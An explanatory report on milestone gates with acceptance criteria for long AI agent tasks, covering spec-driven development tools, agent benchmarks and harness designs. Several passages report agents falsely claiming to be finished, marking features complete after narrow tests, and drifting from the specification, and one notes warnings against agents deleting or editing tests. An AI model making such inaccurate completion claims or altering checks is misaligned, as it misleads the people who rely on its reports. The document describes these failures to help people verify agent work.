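# Milestone gates with explicit acceptance criteria in long agent tasks

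## What a milestone gate is and which failures it is meant to catch

A milestone gate is a point in a long task where someone checks the work so far against conditions set beforehand and lets it continue only if it meets them. Software engineers have run projects this way since the 1970s. Developers now do the same with AI agents, which can work on one task for hours or days without a person watching each step.

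An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file, then reads the result and chooses the next call, until it stops. The harness is all the software, prompts and files around the model that give it tools, memory, checks and rules for stopping. The specification, or spec, is the written statement of what the requester wants, in the version they first approved.

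As a running example, suppose an online shop asks an agent to "let customers download their full order history as a CSV file" (a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open). The shop attaches three conditions. The download must work for accounts with 100,000 orders, add no new dependency (an outside software library that the shop does not already use), and never show another customer's orders. Each condition can fail while the feature looks finished. For example, a developer who tests the download on an account with a dozen orders will get a correct file even if the download fails for accounts with 100,000 orders.

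### How an agent works for hours

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything the agent reads or writes takes up room in that window, including command output that no longer matters. Long tasks produce a lot of text. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks in a text terminal, and the average run took 239 turns and 89 minutes. It used 9.8 million tokens (word fragments), including old text that the harness sent to the model again at each turn.

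When the context window fills up, the harness has to drop something. It usually does this by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary that the agent continues from. The summary loses detail, and nobody can be sure which details are missing. In the CSV example, "never show another customer's orders" might be shortened to "handle security", which the agent could later satisfy with a login page.

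Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares long-running agent work to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the shift before. The company's remedy is to keep written records outside the conversation. In a conference session that AI Engineer (2026) published, the speaker describes an initial agent that turns a loose request, such as building a clone of the chat program Slack, into files that outlast any single session, including a feature list. Spec-driven development also relies on such files, with an agent working from a written specification, plan and task list instead of from a chat. Gates depend on them too, because a condition that exists only in the conversation may be gone by the time anyone checks it.

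### Three failures of long runs

False completion is an agent's claim that work is done when it is not. Anthropic saw this when it asked Claude to build a copy of the company's chat website over many sessions. Late in the project, a new session would see that some features were already built and declare the job done. One cause may be the limited context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it neared its context limit, a behaviour sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers changed the harness to counter this, and they warn that such fixes become outdated as models improve.

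In the same website project, Anthropic found that the agent tried to build the whole application in one go and ran out of context partway through. It started the next session with a half-built feature and no notes, so it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Compaction did not prevent this, because the summary did not always give the agent clear instructions.

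Drift is a growing gap between the agent's work and the original specification. An agent working on the CSV download might notice a slow database query, start to reorganise the order tables, and end the day having sped up the database but not built the download. Published cases of drift are vaguer than those of the other two failures. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents on more complex tasks still went off track over time, even after an initial agent had split the specification into tasks and the coding agent took them one by one, but the post's opening account does not describe a particular run. Experiments on re-reading the specification measure drift more closely.

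The most detailed classification of such failures by frequency comes from systems in which several agents with different roles work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 modes and three classes: faults in system design (44.2% of failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%), and faults in verifying the task (23.5%). The verification class consists of stopping too early (6.2%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), and checking wrongly (9.1%). Two modes in the other classes resemble drift: disobeying the task specification (11.8%) and derailment from the task (7.4%). Together these five modes account for 42.7% of the failures, a rough measure of the share that gates might catch. The classification has no separate mode for half-built work. A gate would detect the most common mode, repeating steps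 already taken (15.7%), only through the lack of results.

These shares are dated, since they come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. They also include misunderstandings between agents, which an agent working alone cannot have. The shares are better evidence that the failures are distinct and recur than of how often a current agent commits each one.

### Progress without completion

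Newer measurements separate getting somewhere from getting finished. Li and colleagues built their benchmark from 46 tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a broken data pipeline, and divided each into subtasks with automatic checks. A run's score is the weighted average of its subtask scores:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here each r is the score on one subtask, between 0 and 1, and each w is its weight. The researchers counted a run as finished if R reached 0.95 within 90 minutes. Of 782 runs, 50 (6.4%) finished, 491 (62.8%) made partial progress, and 241 (30.8%) achieved almost nothing, scoring below 0.05. Runs that came close, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, outnumbered the finished ones by 90 to 50.

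The researchers found that 79% of unfinished runs were still working when time ran out. A gate would not have given these runs more time, but it might have left them with completed parts instead of many partial ones. In 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own with the task unfinished, and 14 of those runs had already scored 0.75 or more. Seven models stopped on the same set of legal matters with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

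The models have improved since. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 mostly newer models on 77 tasks and allowed three hours for each. Of 1,145 runs, 192 (16.8%) finished. The strongest model, GPT-6-astra, reached an average score of 0.69 and finished 37 of the 77 tasks. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the second test had more tasks and allowed twice the time, but both show a clear gap between progress and completion.

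In the October study, whenever an agent declared itself finished, the harness ran the task's checks and sent the agent back to work if they failed. Li and colleagues found that 92% of these claims came from runs that never passed. A single failed run can add many claims to that figure, and GPT-6-astra averaged 24 per failed run. The agents also could not see the tests, and on many tasks they had to infer the required behaviour from examples. Some of the false claims may therefore reflect missing information more than poor judgment, but an agent's claim that it has finished is still weak evidence that it has.

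### The parts of a gate

A gate replaces that statement with a check designed before the work began. It has five parts, which the table shows for one stage of the CSV request.

| Part | What it is | In the CSV example |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A part of the task with a result that someone can check on its own | The server produces the file for a logged-in customer; the download button comes later |
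| Criteria | Conditions, stated before the work, that must hold for the milestone to count as done | A test account with 100,000 orders yields a file with all 100,000; a request for another customer's file returns an error and no orders; the list of outside libraries is the same as before |
| Evidence | What the evaluator examines | The file itself, the server's reply to the forbidden request, and a comparison of the library lists, all from the current code |
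| Verdict | A pass or a fail, given by the evaluator | A script reports pass or fail for each criterion |
| What follows a failure | Repair, or a stop | The agent receives the failed criterion and tries again; after three attempts the run stops and a person takes over |

The evaluator decides whether the work passes the gate. It can be a script, a person, the same agent or another model. The choice matters because an agent that judges its own work can make the same mistake at the gate that it made while doing the work.

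An agent's report at the end of a stage, for example that the export works and that it has tested large accounts, is not a gate. The agent chooses what to mention, nobody has fixed in advance what the report must establish, and the run continues whatever it contains. Measurement alone is not a gate either. In the October benchmark, Li and colleagues ran the checks every 30 minutes and recorded the score, but a low score had no effect on the run. Sixty-five runs ended clearly below their own score at the half-hour or one-hour mark, mostly in games and puzzles where later actions damaged earlier work. A gate at the earlier mark would at least have established a good state to return to.

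A test at the end of the run also has criteria and a verdict, but it catches mistakes late. Suppose the agent's first database query doesn't filter by customer and fetches everyone's orders. A gate after the first milestone catches this when only one file depends on the query. By the end of the run, the download page, the code that splits large exports into pieces and perhaps some of the agent's own tests all depend on it. A run that exhausts its budget halfway may also never reach the final test.

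### Where the idea comes from

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan of IBM argued for checking early because fixing an error then cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as fixing it in the last half of the process. He divided programming into operations, each with its own exit criteria, and argued that without them a checkpoint is "too negotiable to be useful". A design, for example, had to be so detailed that one design statement would become three to ten instructions of code. A small team then inspected it, and the designer had to correct every error the team found before anyone could say the checkpoint had been met. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, confirmed the corrections. If they changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. At the insurer Aetna, design and code inspections caught 82%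 of the errors ever found in one program. Testing of the individual modules found the rest, and six months of use turned up no more. This was a single program by two programmers, and Fagan cautioned that IBM's results might not carry over to every situation.

Fagan's criteria governed when an operation could end, and in 1985 Ronald Radice and colleagues at IBM added conditions for starting one. The reference page *Entry, Task, Validation, Exit* lists the four elements their scheme gives every task: the preconditions and inputs that must exist before work starts, the work itself, the checks on it, and the criteria for leaving the task. Under such a rule, an agent could not start on the download button while the export behind it was half-built. NASA also sets entry conditions for inspections. Its software engineering handbook makes the author of a piece of work responsible for meeting the entrance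 criteria before colleagues inspect it, so that inspectors do not spend their time on unready material.

The software engineer Barry Boehm (1988) wrote that the main purposes of a process model are to set the order of the stages and the criteria for moving between them. In 1996 he proposed three "anchor point" milestones, for a project's objectives, its architecture and its first working version. Boehm (2000) explains in *Spiral Development* that to pass one, the work must be correct, and stakeholders such as users, customers and developers must also review the plan and commit to continuing.

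A precise acceptance criterion can still be wrong, as Boehm had seen. In the early 1980s, TRW and a government customer wrote into a contract that an information system must respond in under one second. After 2,000 pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that only a highly customised design could meet that condition, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The two sides then built a prototype and learned that users would be satisfied 90% of the time with a four-second response, which a $30 million system could deliver. A gate that enforced the one-second limit would have worked as designed and still held the project to the more expensive system.

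## Spec-driven development and how people practise it

TRW's team produced 2,000 pages of requirements before its architects found the flaw in the contract. A developer who works with an AI agent can have a specification within minutes, because the agent drafts it. Writing specifications first is an old practice that now takes much less work, and it has spread fast. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, searched public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2026 and found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). Developers and their agents had added 92% of the files that year. The repository count somewhat overstates how widely the practice has spread, since a single app-generating service created 13,749 of the repositories.

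Many of these files come from tools that take a developer and an agent through a fixed series of documents. The three most widely adopted are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec.

### The documents in order

Spec Kit starts with a "constitution", a document of the team's standing rules for every task in a project, such as requiring a plan for undoing every database change. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* advises teams to use rules they already follow or have explicitly agreed on, and not to invent rules to fill the template. The online shop might put "add no new dependency" in its constitution if it wants that rule to apply to all future work.

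The next step is the specification, which states what the software should do and why; technology choices come later. With Spec Kit, the developer types a short description and the agent writes the full document, as GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) explained at the tool's launch. GitHub's guide for existing projects includes an example much like the CSV download, a prompt for an export on an orders page, limited to "the rows visible to the signed-in user". That covers the shop's privacy condition, but the prompt sets no size requirement, so an agent could satisfy it with an export that fails at 100,000 orders.

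Developers can use two optional steps to find such gaps. In the "clarify" step, described in Microsoft Learn's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*, the agent asks questions about the specification and updates it with the developer's answers. In the "checklist" step, the agent writes checks on the requirements themselves, such as whether they are complete and clear. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* recommends both steps before planning if the feature is meant for production or the request is ambiguous. Developers can skip them for quick experiments.

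Kiro's equivalent is a requirements file, in which it drafts user stories (short statements of who wants what, and why) with acceptance criteria in the form "when X happens, the system shall do Y". According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the developer should add missing cases, make sure the criteria are testable and confirm the file before Kiro writes the design. OpenSpec divides this stage into two documents. The default workflow in Fission AI's *@fission-ai/openspec* package begins with a proposal, which explains why the change is needed and which parts of the system it affects, and continues with the requirements.

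The plan, which Kiro and OpenSpec call the design, describes how to build the feature. The developer supplies technology choices and constraints, and the agent works out the components, data structures and error handling. For the CSV download, the plan would specify whether the server assembles the whole file in memory or sends it in pieces, which could determine whether the download works for large accounts. GitHub tells developers to check at this stage that the plan reuses the project's existing dependencies. A reviewer at the shop could therefore reject a new CSV library before any code relied on it. According to Kiro's documentation, the developer should confirm that the design is feasible and meets every requirement before moving on.

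The task list divides the plan into pieces of work for the agent. Kiro gives each task an expected outcome and records which tasks depend on others. In Spec Kit, an "analyze" step then compares the specification, plan and tasks. GitHub wants developers to run it before any coding, while they can still change the plan and tasks easily. If no task for the CSV download covers requests for another customer's file, this step should reveal the omission.

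Then the agent writes the code. Kiro's *Specs* explains that Kiro can run a whole task list at once, in "waves" of tasks that do not depend on each other. A wave ends when its tasks are complete, even if nobody has checked them. Spec Kit ends with a step called "converge", in which the agent compares the code with the specification, plan and tasks and adds any missing work as new tasks. GitHub's *Spec Kit* says to repeat the cycle until the result is "Converged". This comes close to a gate, but Spec Kit's commands are prompts, so the agent that wrote the code also judges it unless the developer switches to another agent.

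### Where a person has to approve

The table sets out the three workflows, based on the tools' documentation and the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues. The lengths are medians from the repositories they studied.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Constitution, specification, plan, tasks | Requirements, design, tasks | Proposal, specifications, design, tasks |
| Approval | The developer starts each step | The developer confirms each phase | None required |
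| Check on the code | "Converge", by the agent | Optional tests derived from the requirements | Optional "verify" command |
| Scope of one specification | One requested change | One feature | One capability of the system, plus separate files for each change |
| After the work | The team decides | The developer keeps updating the file | The tool merges the change into the main specification and archives the record |
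| Length of a specification | 1,286 words | 877 words | 527 words for a capability, 334 for an open change |

OpenSpec requires the least from the developer. A single command creates all four documents and reports that they are ready for implementation. Fission AI's *OpenSpec* advertises "no rigid phase gates". Kiro has a similar shortcut, Quick Spec, which generates its three files without stopping for approval.

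In all three tools, most of the documented approvals come before any code is written. A developer can review every document carefully and still have no checkpoint between the first task and the last. GitHub's quick start guide suggests building complex projects in phases and validating the core before adding to it, but leaves this to the developer. Of the five tools that Agarwal and colleagues compare, Conductor, a smaller one, comes closest to a series of milestone gates. In their comparison, it is the only one that requires approval of the specification, the plan and each phase of the work, with a manual check per phase.

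### How long a specification stays in use

Finished code leaves the question of what to do with the specification. The usual vocabulary comes from Böckeler's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025). Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguished three kinds of practice:

- In **spec-first** development, the team writes a specification before the code and uses it for the task at hand.
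- In **spec-anchored** development, the team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes.
- In **spec-as-source** development, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it.

Suppose the shop decides a year later that the CSV file should include refunds. A spec-first team writes a new specification for that change and may never look at the old one. If the new specification omits the privacy condition, no step in the process restores it. A spec-anchored team adds refunds to the existing document, which still contains the privacy condition. A spec-as-source team makes the same edit and regenerates the code.

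*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a practitioner's guide that favours the approach, recommends the spec-first kind for prototypes and one-off features. For most production systems it prefers the spec-anchored kind, in which tests derived from the specification fail when the code departs from it. Generating all code from a specification is already routine in a few fields. Car engineers, for example, build control algorithms as diagrams in Simulink and generate certified code that nobody edits by hand.

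Language models make this harder because they can produce different code from the same specification. Böckeler saw this on repeated runs with Tessl, a tool then in private beta. She could make the results more repeatable by adding detail to the specification, but this reminded her how difficult it is to write one that is complete and unambiguous.

In 2025 Böckeler judged both Kiro and Spec Kit to be spec-first in practice. The distinctions between approaches have since become less clear. GitHub now lets teams freeze each specification as a historical record, maintain it as a living contract, or update the documents with discoveries from the code. OpenSpec keeps a library of current specifications alongside a folder of changes, according to its launch announcement on Y Combinator's site.

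Some teams build their own loop. In the one that Apache Magpie's *spec driven development* page describes, one command compares the specifications with the code and turns the gaps into work items. Another looks for functions that are in the code but not in the specifications, and adds them to the specifications on a separate branch, where a person can reject them. Without this review, an agent's mistake could become an official requirement.

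### What developers do with these tools

Most accounts of spec-driven development come from people who sell or promote it. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, carried out the broadest independent study so far. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released their own tool, and analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were relevant. They also examined 266 repositories containing 36,890 specifications. They drew these repositories from the full collection and a separate search for Kiro files, keeping projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), an open-source licence and at least ten recorded edits to specifications. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files in this sample, so the repository figures describe OpenSpec users best.

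The specifications contain much more technical detail than the tools' makers recommend. The researchers had a language model classify 1,000 documents. Nearly all stated requirements, but an estimated 77.6% also described how to build the software, and 58.2% had a section or more of such detail. GitHub tells Spec Kit users to keep the technology out of the specification, yet 88% of the Spec Kit files had at least a section of technical detail.

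Interviewees added detail where they expected the agent to fail, or where it could not know something, such as how an internal service reports errors. But three-quarters of the specifications with technical detail named particular classes, functions, files or library versions, which can change when someone reorganises the code. A gate that took its criteria from such a specification might reject a working CSV export because someone had renamed a function.

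Developers also commonly skip specifications for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the sample describe new features. One interviewee said there was no time for the process when fixing an urgent fault in a live system. This is understandable, but a hurried change to how the shop looks up customers, made without a specification, could expose other people's orders.

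#### Reading and checking

People often approve specifications without reading them in full. Ten of the 13 tool users read specifications only in part or left most of the review to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together. The repositories show few signs of a second reader, since 98.3% of the files had recorded edits from only one person and bots had written 68.5% of the line-by-line comments. People may have discussed the documents outside the repositories.

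The interviewees' workflows fell into three groups. Seven people approved each phase, sometimes after only skimming the document. Ten approved the specification and then let agents build with little supervision, relying on tests and on other agents to review the work. Three specified a whole system before any coding, in some cases over months. A gate during the run matters most to the second group, because nobody is watching when the agent goes wrong.

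Nearly all participants checked the code with tests that agents had written, and only some also read the code. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in all three. If the agent takes "full order history" to mean the last twelve months, the specification, code and tests will all use that meaning, and every test will pass.

Acceptance criteria may help with verification. Of the eleven participants who set or checked the criteria themselves, or defined or reviewed the tests, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues say they cannot show that these practices prevented any defects, and people who write their own criteria may simply feel more confident. The researchers still suggest that human effort may be more useful on criteria than on inspecting code line by line.

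#### Keeping specifications current

Most specifications appear to go unrevised after they are first committed. In the sample, 81.5% had a single recorded commit, though this figure overstates how many were never changed. OpenSpec moves every completed change to an archive, and the researchers' method loses a file's earlier history when it moves, so 95% of OpenSpec's archived records show one commit, compared with 47% of its living specifications. But Spec Kit and Kiro have no such archiving step, and 74% of their files also had a single commit.

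Participants described two ways in which the code and the specification come to differ. The agent may depart from the specification while building, or the code may change later without the specification being updated. Suppose a specification says that a login session ends after 30 minutes, but the code ends it after 60. The code is wrong if the agent introduced the difference, but the specification is out of date if the team later decided on 60. An automatic comparison finds the same mismatch in both cases and does not show which side to correct.

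#### Benefits and costs

Eighteen of the 21 participants said that specifications made agents more reliable. The models had also become much better over the same period, and participants could not separate the two effects. One attributed the gain largely to the models. A team on Reddit compared spec-driven development with direct prompting and reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was any better.

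Agarwal and colleagues offer another explanation for the reported benefit: writing a specification makes developers decide what they want. Several interviewees found gaps in their own thinking when they read the agent's draft. If this is the main cause, any practice that makes people plan first should work about as well, including the planning modes in ordinary coding agents. To test this, the researchers propose giving three agents identical tasks. The first would receive a specification, the second would work without seeing the one its developer had written, and the third would have no specification.

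### Tool makers and tool users

The eight tool makers worked differently from the 13 users, and the difference indicates how far practice has moved from the official method. The counts below are derived from Agarwal and colleagues' record of which participants supported each finding.

| Practice or experience | Makers (of 8) | Users (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept technical detail out of specifications | 6 | 2 |
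| Chose when to use the method by task size or complexity | 2 | 6 |
| Chose by risk or uncertainty | 4 | 3 |
| Read specifications in full | 4 | 3 |
| Kept revising the specification during implementation, or discarded it | 7 | 0 |
| Saw agents depart from the specification while building | 1 | 7 |
| Found that specifications reduced review or mental effort | 4 | 1 |

Seven users but only one maker described agents straying from the specification. The counts are small and include only people who raised the subject, so a low count does not mean the others disagreed. The groups also differ in experience and working conditions. Makers may write better specifications, or they may be slower to notice faults in a method they promote. Many of them also built a workflow around their own habits, while users had to adapt someone else's. Only two of the 21 participants, both users, worked with a tool's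 default settings.

Whether developers use a task's size or its risk to decide when to write a specification affects whether a gate has criteria to check. A one-line change to the shop's access rules, for example, is small but high-risk. A developer who goes by size would skip the specification and its criteria, while one who goes by risk would write both.

### Objections and replies

Böckeler based her criticism on trials of Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug, and it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She tried Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature, a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. It generated so many repetitive files that she never finished the implementation. She thought that in the time she spent running the tool and reading its output, she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance and felt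 more in control. She would rather review code than "all these markdown files". These were one engineer's trials of early versions, but the Reddit discussions a year later include the same complaint about small changes.

Proponents largely agree that small changes don't need the full process. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) states that "Not every change needs the full lifecycle", and Spec Kit's maintainers send small fixes through an ordinary review. Kiro's documentation recommends plain chat for quick exploration and describes a separate type of specification for bugs. In October 2026 Microsoft published a follow-up post on adapting Spec Kit to an organisation's own standards.

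The amount of reading is harder to reduce without losing something. OpenSpec's files have a shorter median length than Spec Kit's, which supports Fission AI's description of OpenSpec as the lighter tool, but the medians exclude the accompanying plans and task lists. Kiro's Quick Spec saves time by removing the approvals, which are when a person would notice a missing condition.

Another objection is that this is the waterfall model under a new name. In that model, a team completes all the requirements, then the design, then the code, and tests at the end. Böckeler doubts extensive up-front design is a good idea, because developers have kept control of their work best through small, iterative steps. Fission AI makes a similar criticism of Spec Kit and describes OpenSpec as "iterative not waterfall", because the developer can change any document at any time. Kiro's documentation also treats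 late changes as normal. The developer edits the requirements and has Kiro update the design and tasks to match.

Breaux and Singhal (2026), who also worked on the study of practitioners, accept part of the comparison with the waterfall model in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*. They recall that Winston Royce criticised the model as early as 1970 because requirements were only analysed on paper until testing, when people first experienced them. They now see software development swinging back towards planning, since agents make code much less work to write and engineers see less of it.

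Royce's objection is weaker when an agent can write code quickly. If an agent can build the CSV export in an afternoon, the shop can discover a bad requirement that evening and start again, but only if someone tries the result before the agent builds more on top of it. The tool makers seem to agree in practice, as seven of the eight did not treat the specification as settled once coding began. Four of the five participants who settled it before coding were users rather than tool makers.

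The most serious objection for long tasks is that agents do not reliably follow the documents. In Böckeler's trial, Spec Kit's research step correctly described classes that already existed in the code. The agent later mistook the descriptions for new requirements and built the classes again. At other times it took a rule in the constitution much too far. She concluded that a large context window does not ensure that the agent uses everything in it, and that the checklists offer no guarantee either, because a model interprets them.

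Spec Kit and OpenSpec address this with more checking, through the commands "converge" and "verify" respectively. One tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that a verification command like these worked about half the time. To check the 100,000-order condition, the shop would learn more from a script that downloads the file and counts the rows than from one of these commands.

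## How a long task is cut into milestones

Spec Kit and Kiro both produce task lists, but a task is not always a milestone. After an agent finishes "add an index to the orders table", the team may still be unable to tell whether customers are closer to getting their file. So how a team divides the work determines which problems it can catch at its gates.

### What makes a good milestone

A milestone's result should be visible from outside the code, as in "The customer receives a file with ten orders." "The export module is complete" fails this test because an evaluator would have to read the module and judge whether it is complete.

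The agent should also be able to finish the milestone in one loop of planning, coding, testing and repair, preferably before a new session or compaction interrupts it. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that how finely to divide a task depends on the task's structure and on the abilities of the system doing it. One method it covers, ADaPT, splits a step further only when the agent has failed at it.

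The most careful published attempt to settle on a milestone size is *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that reconstructs 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. *SWE-Milestone* found whole releases too coarse, since each one merges hundreds of related changes. It found single commits (individual recorded changes) too fine and too uneven, because many only fix a typo while a few contain most of the work. It therefore grouped commits that together deliver one function, split the groups that were too large, and merged the smallest into their neighbours. The resulting milestones average 570 lines of code. The benchmark was designed to test agents, not to run gates, so this figure is a reference point rather than a target.

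A milestone should depend as little as possible on later parts, or its gate will have nothing complete to check. Dependencies are hard to identify without running the code. Deng and colleagues note that the order of commits suggests links between unrelated changes, and they discovered some real dependencies only when they built and ran the milestones.

Finally, each milestone should end in a working state. Anthropic asks its agents to leave code that a team could merge into a product's main version. The code should have no major bugs and enough documentation for the next developer to start a new feature without first cleaning up an unrelated mess. If the next milestone goes badly, the agent can return to that state.

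### Layers and slices

Programmers often divide a feature by layer. For the CSV download, the agent would first write the database query, then the server code that turns the results into a file, and then the page with the download button. No customer could download anything until all three layers were finished. The first gate could check that the query returns the right orders, but not that a spreadsheet program opens the file. If the design turned out to be too slow for large accounts, the agent might not discover this until the end and have to change all three layers.

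The alternative is to divide the feature into thin slices. Each slice does very little, but it works. The first table in the overview of gates treated everything on the server as one milestone. A finer division of the CSV request has four:

| Milestone | What someone can observe at the end | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten-order download | A logged-in test customer opens the download address and receives a file with their ten orders | Protection against other customers, large accounts, the page |
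| 2. Access control | A request for another customer's file, or a request without a login, returns an error and no orders | Large accounts, the page |
| 3. Large accounts | An account with 100,000 orders yields a complete file | The page |
| 4. Page and error states | A customer clicks a button and receives the file, or sees a clear message if the download fails | Nothing |

The ban on new dependencies applies to every slice, so every gate has to compare the library lists. The shop also shouldn't release the first slice to customers before the second has passed.

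When a task is sliced this way, the agent will probably rewrite some of its own code. The simplest way to build the ten-order download is to assemble the whole file in memory, but at the third milestone the agent may have to send the file in pieces. If the shop considers large accounts the riskiest part, it can move that milestone earlier or test sending files in pieces first.

### Anthropic's feature list

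The harness that Anthropic published in November 2025 divides the work into features that a user would notice. It was a response to the company's website project, where agents left features half-built and declared the work finished too early. In the first session, the agent lists everything the finished product should do, starts a progress log, writes a script to launch the application and makes an initial commit, but builds no features. Later sessions use the same tools and harness and differ from the first only in their opening prompt.

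For the copy of Anthropic's chat website, the list had more than 200 features. One entry requires that the "new chat" button create a fresh conversation. The entry also has five test steps, such as clicking the button and confirming that the conversation appears in the sidebar, and a field called "passes", set to false. Because every feature starts out as failing, an agent that takes over a half-finished website in a later session has a long list of the missing work.

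Every later session then follows a fixed routine, which two Anthropic employees also set out in a conference talk, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*:

1. The agent confirms which directory it is working in, then reads the progress log and the history of commits.
2. It starts the application and runs a basic test. For the chat website, it opened a new chat, sent a message and waited for a reply. If this fails, the agent repairs the application before adding anything.
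3. It picks one feature that does not yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, the agent changes "passes" to true, commits the code and updates the log.
6. If any features remain, a new session begins with an empty context window.

Anthropic told the agents to change only the "passes" field in the list and strongly warned them not to delete or edit tests. It stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text files.

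The browser matters because Claude tended to mark a feature as complete after narrower tests that did not show whether it worked from start to finish. With browser tools, Claude found bugs that were not apparent from the code. How well a milestone can be checked still depends on the evaluator's tools. Claude could not see the browser's own pop-up alerts through its tools, and features that relied on those alerts had more bugs.

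According to *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a software package with the same two-part design, one coding session typically takes 5 to 15 minutes and a list of 200 features takes many hours. Anthropic reported that working on one feature at a time was critical, but published no measurements of the effect. It had tuned the harness for web applications and left open how well the approach would work for other tasks, such as scientific research.

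### OpenAI's execution plans

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) described a method built around a single document called an "execution plan". The plan must contain everything a newcomer would need to finish the work with only the plan and the current code. An agent that has lost its earlier context can therefore start again from the plan.

Each milestone in the plan opens with a short paragraph that states its goal, work, result and proof. For the shop's third milestone, the goal would be to let customers with very long order histories download them. The work would be changing the server to send the file in pieces. The result would be a download that succeeds for an account with 100,000 orders, where the previous version failed. The proof would be the exact command that requests the file, another that counts its rows, and the expected count.

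OpenAI requires each milestone to be "independently verifiable" and to move the whole plan forward. The agent records its progress separately, in a timestamped checklist of much smaller steps. Whenever it stops, it must split any half-done step into what is finished and what remains. The next session then has the information that was missing when Claude left features half-built.

The method also allows milestones whose only purpose is to test whether an idea works. The plan labels such a milestone a prototype and states in advance what would lead the team to keep or discard it. The shop could use one to generate 100,000 artificial orders and compare two ways of sending them before anyone depends on either. TRW's prototype had a similar purpose, but the company built it only after writing the requirements.

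During the work, the agent is not supposed to ask the user what to do next. It resolves ambiguities itself, records its reasons and moves on to the next milestone. A person can review the plan beforehand, but after that the proof at each milestone depends on the agent running the commands and reading the results honestly. OpenAI reports that a very similar document enabled its coding agent, Codex, to work for more than seven hours from one prompt, though the length of the run doesn't show how good the work was.

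### Four files and a 25-hour run

In a longer run in February 2026, OpenAI's Derrick Choi gave Codex an empty project, full access and the job of building a design tool (*Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, 2026). The agent, running the GPT-5.3-Codex model, worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code.

Choi divided the instructions among four files:

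- The **prompt file** fixed the target. It contained the goals and non-goals, the hard constraints, the deliverables, and a "done when" section with checks and a demonstration.
- The **plan file** divided the work into milestones small enough to finish in one loop, each with acceptance criteria and the commands to check them.
- The **implementation file** told the agent how to work: follow the plan, keep changes within scope, and run the checks after each milestone.
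- The **documentation file** recorded what was finished, what came next, which decisions the agent had made and why, and any known problems.

The plan file also contained a stop-and-fix rule, which required the agent to repair any failed check before moving on. This rule turns each milestone into a gate, although the agent runs the gates itself. The checks included automated tests, a search for common coding errors, and an attempt to build the finished program. In one case Choi shows, the search for coding errors found problems, and the agent fixed them before continuing.

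Keeping the target separate from the plan lets the agent revise the plan without changing the target. On the CSV task, for example, the agent could change how it intends to handle large accounts without editing the file that contains the 100,000-order requirement.

The finished tool let users draw and edit designs, work on them together, comment, restore earlier versions and export designs as code. Choi called the run "an experiment, not a production rollout" and the result "not perfect or production-ready". He credited the combination of files and checks for the outcome but did not repeat the run without them, so the model might have done nearly as well with a good specification alone. He also works for the company that sells Codex. This was one run on a new project, with no older code for the agent to break.

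### Subgoals for web agents

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison outside coding, with agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's records. The Google DeepMind researchers had noticed that agents often got stuck partway and repeated the same actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 48% of its runs.

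The same model divided each task into subgoals. For "check my to-do list on GitLab and open the first item", the subgoals were to log in, go to the list, review it and open the first entry. At each step the agent looked back over its actions and worked out which subgoals it had achieved, whether it had completed the current one, and which remained. It then planned its next action around the first unfinished subgoal.

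On a set of 165 tasks, the success rate rose from 23.0% (38 tasks) to 32.1% (53 tasks), and the share of runs that got stuck fell from 48% to 40%. Success on GitLab rose from 30% to 50%, but on Reddit the agent completed one fewer task than before. Part of the gain may come from the additional reasoning at each step, since Wang and colleagues also found that success improved when they let the agent think for longer.

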